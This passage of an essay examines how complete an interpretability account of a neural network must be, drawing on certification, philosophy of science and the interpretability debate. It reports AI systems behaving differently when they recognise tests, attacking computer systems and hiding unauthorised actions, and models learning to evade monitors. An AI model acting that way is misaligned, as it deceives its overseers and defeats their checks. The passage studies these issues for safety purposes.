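Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. A new type of aircraft may make only about 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by the time they wrote. On the first day, regulators need only enough evidence to cover the first few months of a small fleet, and those months add to the record that supports the next, larger stage. An AI developer could also release a model in stages, but the record would carry over only if later users sent the same mix of inputs as earlier ones.

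Developers also tend to retrain a model after it fails, then start counting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 argument against restarting the count, on the grounds that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing.

It is hard to justify a value of *p* for a neural network. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that passed a given check would ever fail from the kind of fault it looks for, or counting how many such systems have run for years without that kind of failure. Nobody has such a record for networks that passed a mechanistic inspection. A partial account is also little help in estimating *p*, because a single fault anywhere in the unexplained part would make the network imperfect. The evidence that Littlewood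 and Rushby list, such as a formal specification and a proof that the program meets it, is much better suited to a small program that checks the network's outputs than to the network itself.

### What other sciences count as complete

Biologists and social scientists also apply partial accounts to cases they haven't studied, and philosophers have asked how much detail these accounts need. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that an explanation of a mechanism should include everything that makes a difference to the phenomenon and nothing else, so it can be complete without containing every detail. For example, an explanation of why an adding machine returns 78 and not 88 for 27 + 51 should mention the tens column but not the colour of the case.

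This standard depends on the phenomenon being explained, and so on the range of inputs. An adding machine's ability to carry into a fourth column makes no difference to sums that total less than 1,000, so an account that omits it is complete for those sums but not for larger ones. To meet the standard on new inputs, researchers would have to know what makes a difference there, which the account was supposed to reveal. They would also have to decide how large an effect must be to count, because nearly every weight in a large network has some tiny effect on the scores.

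Daniel Steel proposed a less demanding approach in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To apply a finding from one species to another, a biologist needs to compare the mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that affect the result. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but is much less dangerous to mice. Rats, mice and people metabolise it similarly at first, but mice are much better at neutralising the harmful product, and people are more like rats at that stage. The comparison supports extrapolating from rats to people, although it leaves out most of human biology.

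The approach answers an old objection to such reasoning, that someone who knew enough about the new case to justify the comparison would no longer need it. But it relies on knowing where differences are likely. Biologists have learned this from many species, whereas researchers have little comparable experience of how networks behave on new inputs. Networks do have the advantage that their weights are the same for old and new inputs, so only their activity can differ. Researchers can record that activity without knowing the right answers, though they would still have to work out which differences matter.

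Steel also noted that a biologist can skip checking the early stages if any difference in them would show up at a later stage. A network with a bottleneck would allow this shortcut, but most transformers don't have a bottleneck.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim turned the question into mathematics. *External Validity* (2014) asks when an effect measured in one population also holds in another. Suppose that a trial in Los Angeles measured the effect of a treatment, and doctors want to predict its effect in New York, where the ages differ. If age is the only relevant difference, then

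P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here *do(x)* means giving the treatment, *y* is the outcome, *z* is age, and the asterisk marks New York. The formula weights the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population. Pearl and Bareinboim showed how to tell whether some formula of this kind will work, using a causal diagram that marks where the populations may differ.

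The same reweighting gives a model's failure rate for a new mix of long and short carries, provided the failure rate within each group stays the same. That condition is easy to break. For instance, the new sums with long carries might also contain more digits than the old ones, which would alter the failure rate within that group even though the network hasn't changed. Somebody has to mark every relevant difference on the diagram, and if they omit one, the formula will be wrong without any warning.

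Researchers can also rescue a poor account by adding an exception after each surprise, such as "the machine carries, except with four digits". The patched account fits every past case but predicts nothing about the next one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count being hard to vary among the most important virtues of an explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its fit by more than the complexity it adds. Another of these virtues is fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when the explanation was written. These virtues help researchers choose between accounts, but they don't establish how complete an account must be before anyone should trust the network.

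### Exact computation as a condition

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) set a condition on the network rather than on the account of it. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data. A close approximation isn't enough, because nothing keeps it close where there were no training data.

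Their clearest case is a network whose neurons output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is made of straight pieces, and the outermost pieces continue in a straight line forever. Suppose such a network has learned x² up to x = 4, and its last piece joins the correct values at 3 and 4, which are 9 and 16. At x = 10 it will return 16 + 7 × 6 = 58, but the right answer is 100. More data from the old range would improve the fit there but would not make the last piece bend. The exception is a linear function, which such a network can represent exactly and can learn to extrapolate if the training data are varied enough.

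According to Rocha and colleagues, the criterion implies that an output inherits the limits of every fitted component on the path that produced it, but not those of components elsewhere in the system. An inspector would therefore need to examine only that path, so a partial account of the system could be enough. For example, if a system uses a network to read two numbers from a photograph and a calculator to add them, the sum is only as reliable as the reading.

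Rocha and colleagues also argue that only a model committed to an exact rule can identify which new questions its training data settle. They tested this on a wave pattern that spreads out from a centre. Recovering the exact rule settled 56.3% of the questions about distant points. Groups of neural networks answered those questions confidently but wrongly, and methods that judge uncertainty by distance from the training data rated the same questions as the most uncertain.

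A network can be usefully reliable without being exact. ARC's trained network with ten weights is wrong only about once in 13,000 pairs of numbers, although ARC could build an exact version by hand with every weight set to 1 or −1. The trained network's mistakes depend on the ratio of the two numbers, not their size, so its error rate stays the same if a user multiplies every number by 1,000. It therefore works on numbers much larger than those it usually saw in training. But it often fails on numbers that all lie between 1,000 and 1,001, so an approximation can be safe for one change in the inputs and useless for another.

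The criterion is also hard to apply where nobody can state the process that generated the data. There is an exact rule for addition, but nobody has written one for recognising a dog or giving good medical advice. Even where an exact rule exists, the criterion does not solve the inspector's problem, because showing that a network computes the rule on every input would require an account of everything that can affect the output.

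### The dispute over full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether the field should still aim for complete accounts of neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team explained why it had given up that aim. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and measuring how closely they reconstructed a model's activity, but could not say what a given reconstruction error meant or how small it had to be. It had also predicted that classifiers built from a few readable features would generalize better to out-of-distribution inputs, but they mostly did not.

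The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of the model, but enough to show that the 0% result was misleading. They couldn't establish the true rate because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

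One reader objected that planning research around its likely impact steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, who co-wrote the article, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

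When Anthropic's team also changed course a year later, Lindsey gave partly practical reasons. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and somebody had to find out why. Each such investigation concerns one incident and can succeed if researchers find what drove it, even if most of the model remains unexplained.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao's main argument is that people can tell when a safety method is likely to stop working only if they know why it works, not just that it has worked so far. Future AI systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones, so knowledge that carries over to them is worth more than a quick result.

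Gao also thinks progress is measurable. The 26 attention heads in the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John have 64 channels each. Gao's team has trained new models with far fewer connections, in which about six channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity. The team tested these circuits by replacing everything outside them with its average over all the training text, which is slightly stricter than using the average over the task's own prompts. Gao concedes that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

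Cammarata is more hopeful about existing models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data. ARC thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands, by the standard of surprise accounting, has 32 weights.

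A reader's reply to Gao makes a point close to the inequality at the start of this section. To answer a question about a model perfectly, a person has to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, and the reader thinks this is impossible for a large model. Good but fallible arguments are hard to make too, because of backup components and components that oppose the main signal. The reader still supports most of the ambitious research, thinking it more likely to apply to very different future systems.

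Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might cover all the relevant data with small regions, each with its own explanation, without finding one explanation for the whole. If so, full understanding in Gao's sense might not exist for some models, but the local explanations together could still support a guarantee. P(not G) would be the share of new inputs that fall outside every region or for which the local explanation is wrong.

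The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest, because they have different goals. Google DeepMind's team wants help with particular problems, which a very incomplete account can provide, as the Sonnet 4.5 case shows. Gao wants grounds for confidence in systems that don't exist yet, and no evidence so far suggests that such an account can provide them.

### Matching the account to its use

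How much of a network someone needs to understand depends on what they will use the account for and what happens if it is wrong.

| Use | What the account must establish | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between models | One model is more likely than the other to follow a sound rule | The buyer gets the worse model |
| Flagging doubtful answers | Flagged answers are wrong more often than the rest | Some errors go unreviewed |
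| Monitoring | Dangerous actions usually leave a recognisable sign | An action goes unnoticed |
| Signing off a system | The failure rate on new inputs is below a stated limit | People rely on a system that fails |

Choosing between two models that did equally well in tests requires the least understanding of how they work. In the Bayesian example, a buyer who picks a model with the internal sign has an 80% chance of getting the sound rule, compared with 20% for a model without it. The buyer doesn't need a full account of either model. Since the buyer has to pick one anyway, even a slightly informative sign is better than choosing at random.

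A flag for doubtful answers needs to be right more consistently, but people can catch what it misses. Suppose a model gets 200 of 10,000 answers wrong. A flag that catches 60% of the wrong answers and wrongly marks 10% of the right ones sends 1,100 answers to human reviewers. Of the 8,900 that go straight to users, 80 are wrong, which is an error rate of 0.9% instead of 2%. On new inputs the flag might catch fewer errors or mark more right answers, so the developer should check a sample of the unflagged answers too.

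Monitoring means watching a system while it works and stepping in when something goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. An incomplete account can still be valuable if harmful behaviour takes many steps. If a monitor notices each unauthorised action 15% of the time, and its misses are independent, it has a 96% chance of noticing at least one of 20 such actions. It has only a 15% chance of noticing a single action that can't be undone.

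Training a model to avoid setting off a monitor may also teach it to hide the sign the monitor detects instead of dropping the behaviour. The other uses share this weakness to a lesser degree. A reader of Gao's article sees it as the main limit on pragmatic methods, and hopes that a deeper account would be harder to evade and would help developers remove the cause. Auditors can avoid the problem by keeping a method out of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions of internal activity in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and confirmed their findings by other methods. Some descriptions were false, but one that pointed to a real problem was still useful.

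Of these uses, only approving a system for inputs unlike the tested ones requires a nearly complete account, or a proof that doesn't need one. The inspector must show that inputs the explained part does not govern are rarer than the tolerable failure rate, or that the unexplained part does well enough on them. A sample of the new inputs can show this if the tolerable rate is one failure in 1,000, but no feasible sample can if it is one in a billion, so the inspector must then rely on knowledge of the design.

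A developer who lacks that knowledge can use a small program, possibly a perfect one, to approve or reject each of the network's outputs, like the one that rejects payments over £100. The inspector then needs a complete account of the program but only a rough failure rate for the network. Nobody can write such a program for open-ended advice. In that case, the developer's best evidence may be an error rate measured on a sample of the new users' questions.
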